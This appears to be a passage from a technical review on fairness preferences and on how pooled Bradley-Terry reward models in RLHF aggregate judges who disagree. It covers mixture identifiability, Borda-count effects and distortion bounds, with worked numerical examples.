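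The researchers considered three ideals. A strict egalitarian splits the total equally. A libertarian gives each person what that person produced. A liberal egalitarian divides the total in proportion to the investments, because people choose how much to invest but not their rate of return. These are the fair amounts for person A, in kroner, in some possible pairings:

| A invests | B invests | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
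|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, doubled | 100, doubled | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 200, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| 100, quadrupled | 200, doubled | 400 | 267 | 400 |

Of the 96 students, 75 offered less than any of the fairness ideals required, so they couldn't be classified individually. Cappelen and colleagues instead fitted a model in which each student has one ideal and a personal weight on fairness. They estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. They had picked these three ideals in advance. Dropping any one of them made the fit much worse, which is good evidence for each but doesn't rule out a fourth.

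No exponent p can describe this disagreement, because a power mean depends only on the payoffs. Every power-mean judge with p below 1 splits a fixed total equally. If a libertarian gave 800 to A and 400 to B, an analyst who recorded only the payoffs would interpret the split as a mistake or favoritism.

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, did not specify the types in advance. Their 174 Swiss university students made a series of choices between two divisions of money. The researchers fitted a finite mixture model, which estimates the preferences and share of each type along with the probability that each student belongs to it. They found three types:

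| Type | Share | Effect on the other person when ahead | Effect on the other person when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to add $1 | pays 19 cents to add $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to add $1 | pays 7 cents to add $1 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | pays nothing significant | pays 78 cents to remove $1 |

Bruhin and colleagues chose three types because models with two or four types classified the students less clearly and produced types with preferences that were unstable over time. When they fitted a single set of preferences to everyone, they estimated that the average student would pay 33 cents to add $1 to the other person's payoff when ahead, which is far from the figure for any of the three types. In this model, the third type's choices also count as random mistakes.

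The three-type model, with 12 parameters, predicted how 160 students would behave in other games almost as well as a model with 640 parameters, four for each student. Students within a type may still differ, because estimates for individuals are noisier, which could offset the benefit of fitting each student separately. The exponents in the budget experiments varied widely, so types may just be a convenient approximation.

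The mixture also depends on who takes part. Bruhin and colleagues found no type that dislikes inequality both when ahead and when behind. But they cite a study by Kerschbamer and Müller in which about two thirds of 3,500 German internet panel members had this preference, and they suspect their all-student sample explains the difference. Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, used a clustering method that trades simplicity against accuracy. They also found three types, but theirs were inequality averse, altruistic and predominantly selfish.

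These participants had money at stake, so the shares can't be applied directly to annotators who judge outcomes for other people. The researchers also knew which choices came from the same person, while the usual reward-model pipeline doesn't use that information.

### Anonymous answers without mistakes

In one favorable case, the analyst doesn't need to know who answered. Suppose that judges never make mistakes, weight two recipients equally and differ only in p. Each judge answers one question anonymously. Since a judge chooses an equal split over (10, 2) only when p is below that pair's threshold, the share of judges who choose it is the share whose exponents lie below the threshold. For example, a population might answer like this:

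| Equal split offered against (10, 2) | Threshold for p | Chose equal split | What this adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.30, 2.30) | −5 | 10% | 10% are below −5 |
| (3.33, 3.33) | −1 | 25% | 15% are between −5 and −1 |
| (4.47, 4.47) | 0 | 45% | 20% are between −1 and 0 |
| (5.24, 5.24) | 0.5 | 70% | 25% are between 0 and 0.5 |

The remaining 30% have exponents above 0.5. With more equal splits, the analyst could trace the whole distribution of p.

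Anonymous answers can also show that some judges don't follow the assumed family of rules. The outcomes (10, 2) and (20, 1) have the same product, so a judge who follows an equally weighted power mean prefers (4.47, 4.47) to either of them exactly when p is below 0. If every judge follows such a rule, the same share should choose the equal split in both comparisons. But a judge who scores outcomes by their total minus b times the gap, with b between about 0.38 and 0.63, would choose the equal split over (10, 2) and reject it in favor of (20, 1). If the shares differ between the two comparisons, some judges are not following an equally weighted power mean.

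The analyst still can't tell whether each judge has a stable rule, because the table would look the same if every judge drew a new exponent from the same distribution before each answer.

### Adding mistakes

When judges make mistakes according to the logistic model with the log power mean, the share choosing the equal split rises smoothly as the split grows, instead of jumping at each judge's point of indifference. This makes differences between judges harder to distinguish from their mistakes.

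If the analyst knows τ and it is the same for everyone, unlimited data would still determine the distribution of p, because the effect of noise with a known shape can be undone. With limited data, undoing it also magnifies the sampling error. When τ is unknown, careless judges who agree can look much like careful judges who don't:

| Equal split offered against (10, 2) | Everyone has p = 0, τ = 3.6 | Half have p = −1 and half p = 1, τ = 5 |
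|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 19% | 20% |
| (4, 4) | 40% | 41% |
| (4.47, 4.47) | 50% | 50% |
| (5, 5) | 60% | 59% |
| (6, 6) | 74% | 72% |

The first population consists of identical judges who follow the product rule. In the second, half the judges follow the sum rule, and the other half would give up a lot of the total for equality. Yet how often the two populations choose an equal split never differs by more than about two percentage points, whatever equal split they are offered.

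Obvious mistakes offer one way to tell the two populations apart. The outcome (1.5, 1.5) is worse for both recipients than (10, 2), but 1.9% of the first population and 1.0% of the second would choose it. To use this difference, the analyst would need hundreds of answers and would have to assume that careless mistakes follow the same logistic curve as close decisions.

### What a split vote can mean

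*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what an analyst can learn about disagreement without assuming a formula for the judges' choices. It assumes that each judge has a stable type but may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A judge may also have no strict preference and, if forced to choose, pick either option with equal probability.

Under these assumptions, anonymous forced choices identify only the average answer to each question. A 50–50 result could mean that all judges are equally unsure, that there are two firm camps or that nobody has a preference. Similarly, if 70% choose the equal division, the share of answers that were coin flips could be anything from zero to 60%. More anonymous answers would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow that range.

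*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the average strength of preference also cannot be recovered. Suppose half the judges prefer one outcome by 4 points on the logistic scale and the other half prefer the alternative by 1 point. On average, judges prefer the first outcome by 1.5 points, but about 63% of answers favor it, the same as if every judge preferred it by 0.51 points.

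Asking the same judge twice helps to separate these cases. Let q be the probability that a particular judge chooses the equal split, and let q̄ be the average of q over all judges. Two different judges disagree with probability 2q̄(1 − q̄), while one judge gives two different answers with probability 2q(1 − q). Averaging the second quantity over judges and subtracting it from the first gives

between-judge disagreement − within-judge disagreement = 2 × variance of q.

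The difference therefore measures how much the judges' stable tendencies vary. For instance, if 70% of answers favor the equal split, two different judges disagree 42% of the time. If judges reverse their own answers 20% of the time, the difference is 22 percentage points, so about half of the disagreement is persistent. The variance of q is half the difference, or 0.11.

These are the results for several populations that split 50–50:

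| Population | Two judges disagree | A judge reverses an answer | No preference, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Half p = −1, half p = 1, τ = 5 | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The last row shows the mixed population from the previous table choosing between (10, 2) and (4.47, 4.47). Judges in the single-type population that looked almost identical to it would reverse their answers 50% of the time. Asking a few dozen judges this question twice could distinguish the two populations. Repeating questions can't distinguish the first row from the third, because that requires giving judges the option of expressing no preference.

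The identity requires that a judge's two answers be independent, given the judge's type. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will seem to have a firmer view than they do. A stable difference between two judges may also come from how they interpreted the instructions rather than from their values.

### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider judges who score each option by a weighted sum of its features and choose by the logistic model. The weights vary between judges, and each judge answers once. If half the judges have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every comparison splits 50–50. Every comparison also splits 50–50 if all the weights are doubled or zero, so no number of two-way comparisons can identify the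 distribution of weights.

It may seem unlikely that anyone has exactly opposite weights when the features are payoffs, because the opposite of wanting people to have more is wanting them to have less. But a poor choice of questions can make ordinary judges behave like opposites:

| Outcome | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 8 | 4 |
| (6, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| (8, 2) | 10 | 2 |

The total rises by 1 and the minimum falls by 1 from each row to the next. Suppose half the judges follow the sum rule, half follow maximin, and each unit is worth 2 points on the logistic scale. The two groups' preferences then cancel out in every pair of these outcomes, and each outcome wins half the time. The same would happen if every judge followed Charness and Rabin's mix with δ = 1/2, since such a judge is indifferent between all three outcomes.

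If the judges instead choose the best of the three, the two populations can be told apart, because an unpopular middle option is a sign of disagreement. Judges who follow the equal mix pick each outcome a third of the time. In the divided population, most sum-rule judges choose (8, 2) and most maximin judges choose (4, 4), so those outcomes get 44% of the choices each and (6, 3) gets only 12%.

In Engelmann and Strobel's version P, the middle division was exactly halfway between the other two, and only 7% of students chose it. When Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the choice with four groups, between 14% and 21% of each group chose the middle division, fewer than chose either of the others. If everyone followed the same rule with logistic mistakes, the middle division would not come last under a linear rule or one that favors compromises, such as the power mean with p below 1. The most likely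 explanation is that the students disagreed, but each chose only once, so we can't tell whether they would have given the same answers a week later.

Chidambaram and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, using simulated users with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, and the researchers used a training method to infer the types and fit a model to each. For the two opposites, the best model predicted 52% and 55% of choices correctly after two-way comparisons and 58% for both after three-way choices. Models trained with the true types got 76% and 77%. The third option helped, but most of the improvement possible in theory didn't happen in practice.

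### When the mixture can be recovered

Two-way comparisons can sometimes identify a mixture if the analyst assumes more about it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, assume exactly two types of judge, each following a Bradley-Terry model. If a share w of judges gives outcome i the strength aᵢ and the rest give it the strength bᵢ, then

P(i over j) = w × aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) + (1 − w) × bᵢ/(bᵢ + bⱼ).

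They prove that with at least five outcomes, the probabilities for all pairs determine w and both sets of strengths, but not which type comes first. There are exceptions, but they form a set of measure zero, so drawing strengths and shares at random from a continuous distribution would almost never produce one.

Four outcomes are too few because they give only six pairs for seven unknowns. Each of the two types has three unknown strengths, since only ratios matter, and w is the seventh unknown. Five outcomes give ten pairs for nine unknowns. This count doesn't prove that the solution is unique, so Zhang and colleagues completed the proof with algebraic geometry and computer algebra. If judges choose the best of three outcomes instead of the better of two, four outcomes are enough.

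The example of opposite judges is one of the theorem's exceptions, so it does not contradict the theorem. The theorem also helps little near an exception. If the two opposite types make up 51% and 49% of the judges, the theorem may apply, but every win rate lies between 49% and 51%. It would take nearly 10,000 answers about a pair just to show that its win rate differs from one half. The proof assumes unlimited data and covers only two types of judges. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, still describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

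Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, need no assumption about the number of types. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, it identifies the whole distribution of judges' weights from one choice per judge under these conditions:

- Each judge chooses among at least three options by the logistic model.
- The options' features vary continuously around zero.
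- The weights are independent of the options a judge happens to see.
- Very large weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) determine it.

Having three options matters because of the curvature of the choice probabilities. When the options are all alike, each is chosen with the same baseline share s. Small differences between the options change these shares. The average weight determines the slope of this change, and the spread of the weights affects its curvature, which is proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). This factor is 2/27 with three options, where s is 1/3, but zero with two, where s is 1/2, so the spread has no effect when there are only two options. This is also why Ge and Halpern's group could not identify the variance of utilities from one comparison per voter.

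| Result | Assumptions | Options per question | What anonymous answers identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues | No formula for choices | Two | Average answer to each question |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Logistic choices, any distribution of weights | Two | Not the full distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two Bradley-Terry types, at least five outcomes | Two | Shares and strengths, with rare exceptions |
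| Fox and colleagues | Logistic choices, continuously varied features | Three or more | Full distribution of weights |

The negative and positive results are compatible. Saravanan and colleagues treat each question separately, whereas the positive results rely on a model of how answers to different questions are related. Chidambaram and colleagues show that choices between two options do not identify every distribution, which leaves open whether they identify distributions within a more restricted class.

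The share choosing one of two options depends only on how many more judges have a given set of weights than have the opposite weights, so judges with opposite weights cancel out. For payoffs, it is natural to assume that every judge prefers a larger total when other things are equal, which means that no two judges have opposite weights. Two-way comparisons can then identify the distribution of weights under conditions much like those of Fox and colleagues, provided the payoffs vary enough. In the example of sum-rule and maximin judges, adding a comparison between (5, 5) and (8, 2) is a first step toward distinguishing the divided population from one in which every judge follows the equal mix. The divided population chooses (5, 5) 75% of the time, and the other population chooses it 95% of the time if its judges make mistakes at the same rate.

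The restriction is harder to defend for written answers. Some judges prefer long answers and others prefer short ones, so opposite weights are realistic.

Estimating the distribution can take a lot of data even when it is identified. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that identification of the cumulative distribution and its quantiles is "irregular" in the model of Fox and colleagues. An estimate of the share of judges below some cutoff therefore improves more slowly with added data than an ordinary average does, so quadrupling the data would not halve the error.

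### Choosing what to collect

The most useful addition is an identifier for each judge, which needn't include a name. In the population where half the judges have p = −1 and half have p = 1, with τ = 5, a judge who chooses (4.47, 4.47) over (10, 2) once has an 81% probability of having p = −1. If the judge makes that choice in three of four independent answers, the probability is 95%. No number of answers without identifiers would allow this classification.

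Identifiers are also useful when all the questions are different. Suppose a judge chooses (4, 4) over (10, 2) but then chooses (10, 2) over (5, 5). No power mean fits both answers, so at least one is a mistake or the judge's rule has changed. Researchers can estimate the noise from how often such contradictions occur, and because no question is repeated, judges can't just repeat an answer they remember.

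More complicated rules require more answers from each judge. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied comparisons from one person identify that person's weights, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features. A power-mean judge with equal weights has only p and τ to estimate, so a few dozen well-chosen questions about money may be enough for a rough estimate. A reward model for text may use thousands of features, and no annotator could answer enough questions to identify a separate weight for each feature.

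Exact repeats are still worthwhile for a small part of the data, because the identity for disagreement doesn't depend on a power mean or a logistic curve. The analyst can space them out and swap the recipients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognize. But after a swap, a judge who favors the first recipient may have a good reason to reverse the answer.

Allowing ties shows how many judges have no strict preference, but not why. A judge might consider (10, 2) and (4, 4) equally good, or might be unable to decide between efficiency and equality. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide" would distinguish these cases. Developers can also train on ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Bradley-Terry model with versions that assign a probability to a tie. Adding tied pairs to the translation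 and summarization data reduced performance with the standard method, but not with these versions.

Three-way choices are most useful when each judge will answer only once. A full ranking gives more information than a choice of the best option, but three long answers take longer to read than two. People may also choose a middle option because it looks like a compromise, which could hide a divided population.

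In any format, the payoffs should vary over many values, including combinations where the total and the minimum don't rise and fall together. This is easy when the options are divisions of money. With written answers, a developer can keep the wording fixed and change only the amounts, so differences in style are less likely to be mistaken for differences in distribution rules. Judge identifiers and repeated comparisons don't help if the developer then fits a single score to all the comparisons, ignoring who made them.

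## What one Bradley-Terry model learns from judges who disagree

The usual reward model gives each output a single score, regardless of who is judging. If judges follow different distribution rules, generally no set of scores matches all their answers, so the fitted scores are a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that these scores rank outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of winning a comparison against the other outputs.

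### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose judges compare every pair of options equally often, and let P(i over j) be the share of answers that favor i over j. Let σ be the logistic function. When option i's score rises slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to

Σⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − P(i over j)],

where the sum runs over the other options. At the best fit this must be zero for every option, since otherwise a small change in the score would reduce the loss. Therefore

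Σⱼ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = Σⱼ P(i over j).

Dividing both sides by the number of other options gives the model's implied average win rate for option i on the left and option i's actual average win rate on the right. The best-fitting scores therefore reproduce every option's average win rate exactly, even if they get individual pairs wrong.

The ranking follows from adding one half, the model's probability that i beats itself, to both sides. The left side becomes f(rᵢ), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − rⱼ) over all options j, including i. Since f is the same for every option and increases with t, an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

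Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry all assumed that the choices come from a Bradley-Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the equation to choices that depend on hidden context, their term for anything that affects an answer but is not given to the reward model. Examples are the judge's identity and, if it affects the answers, the day of the week.

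The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that each option's actual win rate then equals its fitted win rate plus a multiple of its score, so the scores still rank options by Borda count. Sharing parameters across options is a bigger departure from the theorem's assumptions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is linear in fixed features cannot in general reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe how such a reward can even rank one option above another that every judge prefers. This can happen because the same parameters must fit all the comparisons, and other comparisons may affect the loss more than the unanimous one.

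### Sum judges and maximin judges in one model

Suppose 60% of judges follow the sum rule, 40% follow maximin, and nobody makes mistakes. They compare three outcomes for two recipients:

| Option | Total | Minimum | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | 10 | 1 | 60% | 0.27 |
| C (6, 3) | 9 | 3 | 50% | 0 |
| B (4, 4) | 8 | 4 | 40% | −0.27 |

The sum judges rank the options A, C, B, and the maximin judges rank them B, C, A. Each comparison therefore splits 60–40 in favor of the option with the larger total, and the pooled order matches the sum judges' ranking.

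The scores rise by 0.27 for each extra unit of the total. A single judge who followed the sum rule but made many mistakes would produce exactly the same scores. A developer who looked only at the scores would infer that they came from one careless judge who favors efficiency, although none of the judges make mistakes and 40% of them rank the options in the opposite order.

The individual comparisons do suggest that the choices didn't come from a single Bradley-Terry judge. If they had, the odds would multiply. A beats C with odds of 1.5 to 1, and C beats B with the same odds, so A would beat B with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. A actually beats B 60% of the time. The fitted scores imply 57% for A over C, 57% for C over B and 63% for A over B.

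*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives the probabilities closest to the true choice shares among those such a model can produce. Closeness here means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each appears in the data. The fit recovers the true shares if some Bradley-Terry model matches them; otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

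Even an exact fit would not show that the choices came from one judge or a group of like-minded judges. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winners and losers come independently from two sources, as when a developer pairs outputs from a good model with outputs from a bad one. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often the winners' source produces it to how often the losers' source does.

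### Two more options reverse the order

Now suppose the developer adds two options, D (2, 5) and E (2.5, 4), and has judges compare all ten pairs equally often. Every judge considers both new options worse than B and C.

| Option | Place for sum judges | Place for maximin judges | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (6, 3) | 2 | 2 | 75% | 1.04 |
| B (4, 4) | 3 | 1 | 70% | 0.82 |
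| A (9, 1) | 1 | 5 | 60% | 0.42 |
| D (2, 5) | 4 | 4 | 25% | −1.02 |
| E (2.5, 4) | 5 | 3 | 20% | −1.26 |

The model now ranks the first three options C, B, A, although no judge's preferences have changed. Its fitted scores imply that A beats C only 35% of the time, while 60% of judges still choose A over C.

The order changed because each judge contributes only an option's place in that judge's own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the Borda count as the average, over judges, of the option's percentile among all the options. With three options, A was one place above C for sum judges and one place below it for maximin judges, so the majority won. With five, A is still one place above C for sum judges, but it is three places below C for maximin judges, because they rank D and E between the two. A three-place gap for 40% of the judges outweighs a one-place gap for 60%.

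If the pooled order is read as one judge's opinion, the inferred exponent p also depends on which options are compared. Only power means with p above about 0.70 rank the first three options A, C, B, while the order of the five options matches values of p between about 0.11 and 0.5. No judge in the population has an exponent in that lower range, and the apparent shift toward equality comes entirely from the choice of options.

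The learned ranking also depends on how often each option appears in the comparisons. Suppose the developer forms pairs by drawing two options independently, and draws D and E less often than the others. If D and E are each less than a quarter as likely to be drawn as A, B or C, A stays in first place. If they are between a quarter and a half as likely, the order is C, A, B. If they are more than half as likely, the order is C, B, A.

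Near-copies have a similar effect. If we add (3.9, 3.9) and (3.8, 3.8), two slightly worse versions of B, to the original A, B and C, all the judges prefer B to its copies. B's Borda count therefore rises to 70%, ahead of A with 60% and C with 55%. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Procaccia and colleagues had language models judge answers to a single prompt and found that adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than one that gave similar answers less weight.

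Judges can also exploit the Borda count. In the three-option example, the maximin judges get their least favorite option, A. If they all falsely claim to prefer C to B, C's Borda count rises to 70%, overtaking A's, and they get their second choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have this kind of incentive to misreport.

### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which pooling ranks options by how good the judges think they are on average. Each judge's utility for an option is the average across judges plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one option to the next and have the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild technical requirement on its shape, the pooled order matches the order of average utility.

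Disagreement about distribution rules violates this condition. Suppose a judge's utility for an outcome is the amount that, if both people received it, the judge would consider just as good. Every judge then values (4, 4) at 4, so nobody deviates from the average. But sum judges value (9, 1) at 5, while maximin judges value it at 1. The deviations are also correlated across outcomes, since a judge who gives (9, 1) a low value tends to give (6, 3) a low value too.

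In the three-option example, the average utilities on this scale are 4 for B, 3.9 for C and 3.4 for A. This order is the reverse of the pooled order, but it depends on the scale. If sum judges reported the total instead, C would come first with 6.6, and A and B would tie at 6.4.

The pooled order can be wrong even when the majority agrees with average utility about every pair. In a counterexample from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of judges value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. The second option is worth 3 to 90% of judges and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first option has the highest average, 6 against 2.8 and 2, and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But the second option gets 40% of the vote against the first and 90% against the third, so its Borda count is 65%, above the first option's 60%, and the pooled order puts it on top.

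No other method can solve the problem in general, because anonymous comparisons between two options do not reveal the average strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values the first option at 0. In one, half the judges value the second option at 3 and half at −1, and in the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3. The second option's average is 1 in one population and −1 in the other, but the comparisons split 50–50 in both, so any fixed procedure gives the same answer for both and gets at least one wrong. Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result for two judges whose mistakes follow a logistic model. For any algorithm and any size of error, there are two such judges whose average scores differ from the algorithm's output by at least that much.

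Some of these errors could matter a lot for equity. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant have a much stronger preference for hearing about it. Mentioning it would give higher average utility, but the pooled reward model learns to leave it out.

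They also tested pooling on a real data set, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for one trained on both. These annotators differed in their instructions, not their distribution rules, but the experiment shows how a pooled score can fall between two standards and match neither.

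### Why firm judges count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much influence each judge has when the score is a weighted sum of an option's features. Each judge has a personal set of weights and chooses by the logistic model. If the differences between the options' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to

average over judges of (w × the judge's own weights), where w is the average of P × (1 − P).

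Here P is the judge's probability of choosing the first option in a pair. The product P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when the judge is equally likely to choose either option and about 0.02 when the judge chooses one option 98% of the time. Multiplying by w therefore gives judges with firm preferences less influence than they would have in an average of everyone's weights.

With normally distributed features, a judge's influence levels off as their preferences become firmer, because w shrinks only about as fast as the judge's weights grow. Aouad and colleagues' further claim that the firmest judges have no influence at all in the limit is therefore too strong. Compared with a judge whose score differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, a judge with preferences five times as strong has about 1.8 times as much influence, and an infinitely firm judge has only about 1.9 times as much. A firm judge's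 comparisons still count fully, but they provide little information about how much the judge cares.

The simplest example has two types of judge and one option to accept or reject. For 70% of the judges, the option has a utility of 1 on the logistic scale, and for the other 30% it has a utility of −M. The average utility is negative whenever M is above about 2.3. But the judges in favor accept the option 73% of the time, so it gets about 51% of all votes even if the others never accept it. The standard fit therefore gives the option a positive score however large M is.

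The same thing can happen with distribution rules. Suppose a third of the judges have p = −1 and the rest follow the sum rule, all with logistic noise on the log power mean and τ = 5. The first group prefers (5, 5) to (10, 2) by 2.03 points and chooses it 88% of the time. The second prefers (10, 2) by 0.91 points and chooses it 71% of the time. Averaged over all judges, (5, 5) is preferred by 0.07 points, but (10, 2) wins 51% of the comparisons and gets the higher Bradley-Terry score.

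Whether this is a defect depends on what τ measures. A larger τ could reflect stronger feelings or more careful reading, and few people would want careful readers to have more say over how to divide money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How far average utility can fall

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how far a method's average utility can fall below the highest achievable. They assume that every judge's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that judges choose by the logistic model, where η sets how sharply choices respond to utility. At η = 10, a judge choosing between two options whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better one 73% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the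 method achieves.

If each judge makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

when there are many options. If training can move the system as far as it likes from the original model, RLHF simply picks the option with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most D².

| η | Lower bound for every method | Upper bound for the Borda count |
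|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

For large η, the Borda count has a distortion of at least about η, which is roughly twice the minimum. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum.

The lower bound comes from populations in which a few people care a lot. With η = 10, suppose 9% of judges value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so no one can tell from anonymous answers which option is special, even though its average utility is 0.09, about five times that of any other option.

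RLHF can do far worse if training has to keep the system close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where a popular option c appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the original model almost never produces it, so in practice the system can only choose between a and b. Their scores depend mostly on how often each one beats c, and hardly at all on direct comparisons between the two.

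For example, let η = 10 and suppose nearly all the judges value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while five in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Because of those few judges, b beats c slightly more often than a does. If c is at least 3,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b, b gets a higher score than a and RLHF chooses b, even though b's average utility is 0.0005, compared with 0.1 for a. In constructions like this one, the distortion grows exponentially with η.

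Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs that judges compare and the outputs that the original model produces. When the two distributions match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme scores has distortion that grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate up to a constant. When they don't match, the distortion in a typical case also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions, so a ratio of 3,000 contributes a factor of about 8. They conclude that RLHF is a decent way to maximize average utility after all, and developers can reduce the mismatch by having judges compare outputs from the model they are about to train.

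Distortion measures only the judges' satisfaction, so a system with the lowest possible distortion might still give everything to one village if the judges like that division best on average.

### The defense of pooled scores

Reward models have been useful in practice, which would be surprising if they badly misrepresented people's preferences. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. A second label for every comparison would double the cost of labeling, so each pair usually gets only one, and every win rate in the data is 0% or 100%. If one option beats every other (the Condorcet winner), its Borda count is 100%, which no other option can match, so the fit always ranks it first.

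But the theorem is about the labels the developer happened to collect. In the three-option example, a majority of judges prefer A to each of the others, so A is the Condorcet winner in the population. With one randomly chosen judge per pair, A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). C comes first in 24% of such data sets and B in 16%. In the remaining 24%, the labels form a cycle in which each option wins once, and all three get the same score. With all five options, A wins every comparison only 13% of the time.

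A reward model that learns from thousands of similar prompts will average over these accidents and learn something closer to the 60–40 split, which brings back the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a side effect of saving money on labels. If developers instead collected several labels for each pair and trained on the majority's choice, A would come first in both examples, but a 60–40 split would look the same as a unanimous vote.

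Another limit is that there may be no Condorcet winner. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof that, for general preferences, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three judges. Cycles cannot form when judges follow equally weighted power means and there are only two recipients. In that case, the ranking of any two outcomes flips at most once as the exponent p changes, so the judge with the median exponent is always on the majority side and the majority's preferences match that judge's. With three or more recipients, the ranking can flip more than once and cycles can form.

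A different defense is that the Condorcet winner may not be the best choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favors options that many judges find acceptable over polarizing ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people rank blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last.

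With five options, C is a compromise of the same kind. Every judge ranks it second, while 40% rank A last, so there is a reasonable case for choosing C. But the pooled model chose A with only three options, even though C was just as much of a compromise then. The Borda count finds broadly acceptable options only if the other options happen to show how much some judges dislike the alternatives.

Critics also object that the rule favors bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that a model may sound like a "safe average" because of the statistics of its loss function, even if it was never trained to be cautious. A chatbot trained this way might recommend moderate divisions to everyone, which would look like a considered view about fairness.

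### What survives pooling

Pooling does no harm if all the judges follow the same distribution rule and differ only in how carefully they apply it. Every judge then favors the better of two outcomes, so the better outcome has the higher Borda count and the higher fitted score. The analyst can recover the exponent from the order of the scores if the outcomes are varied enough. Even when judges follow different rules, the model preserves the order of any two options that all of them rank the same way, as long as each option has its own score. For example, a pooled model of sum and maximin judges will always rank (5, 5) above (4, 4).

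Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a system that chooses between two options with the probabilities that the pooled scores imply. If utilities are linear in the features and the system faces the same mix of questions as the judges did, then even when judges disagree, the system gives each person the same expected utility as following the answer of a judge picked at random for each question.

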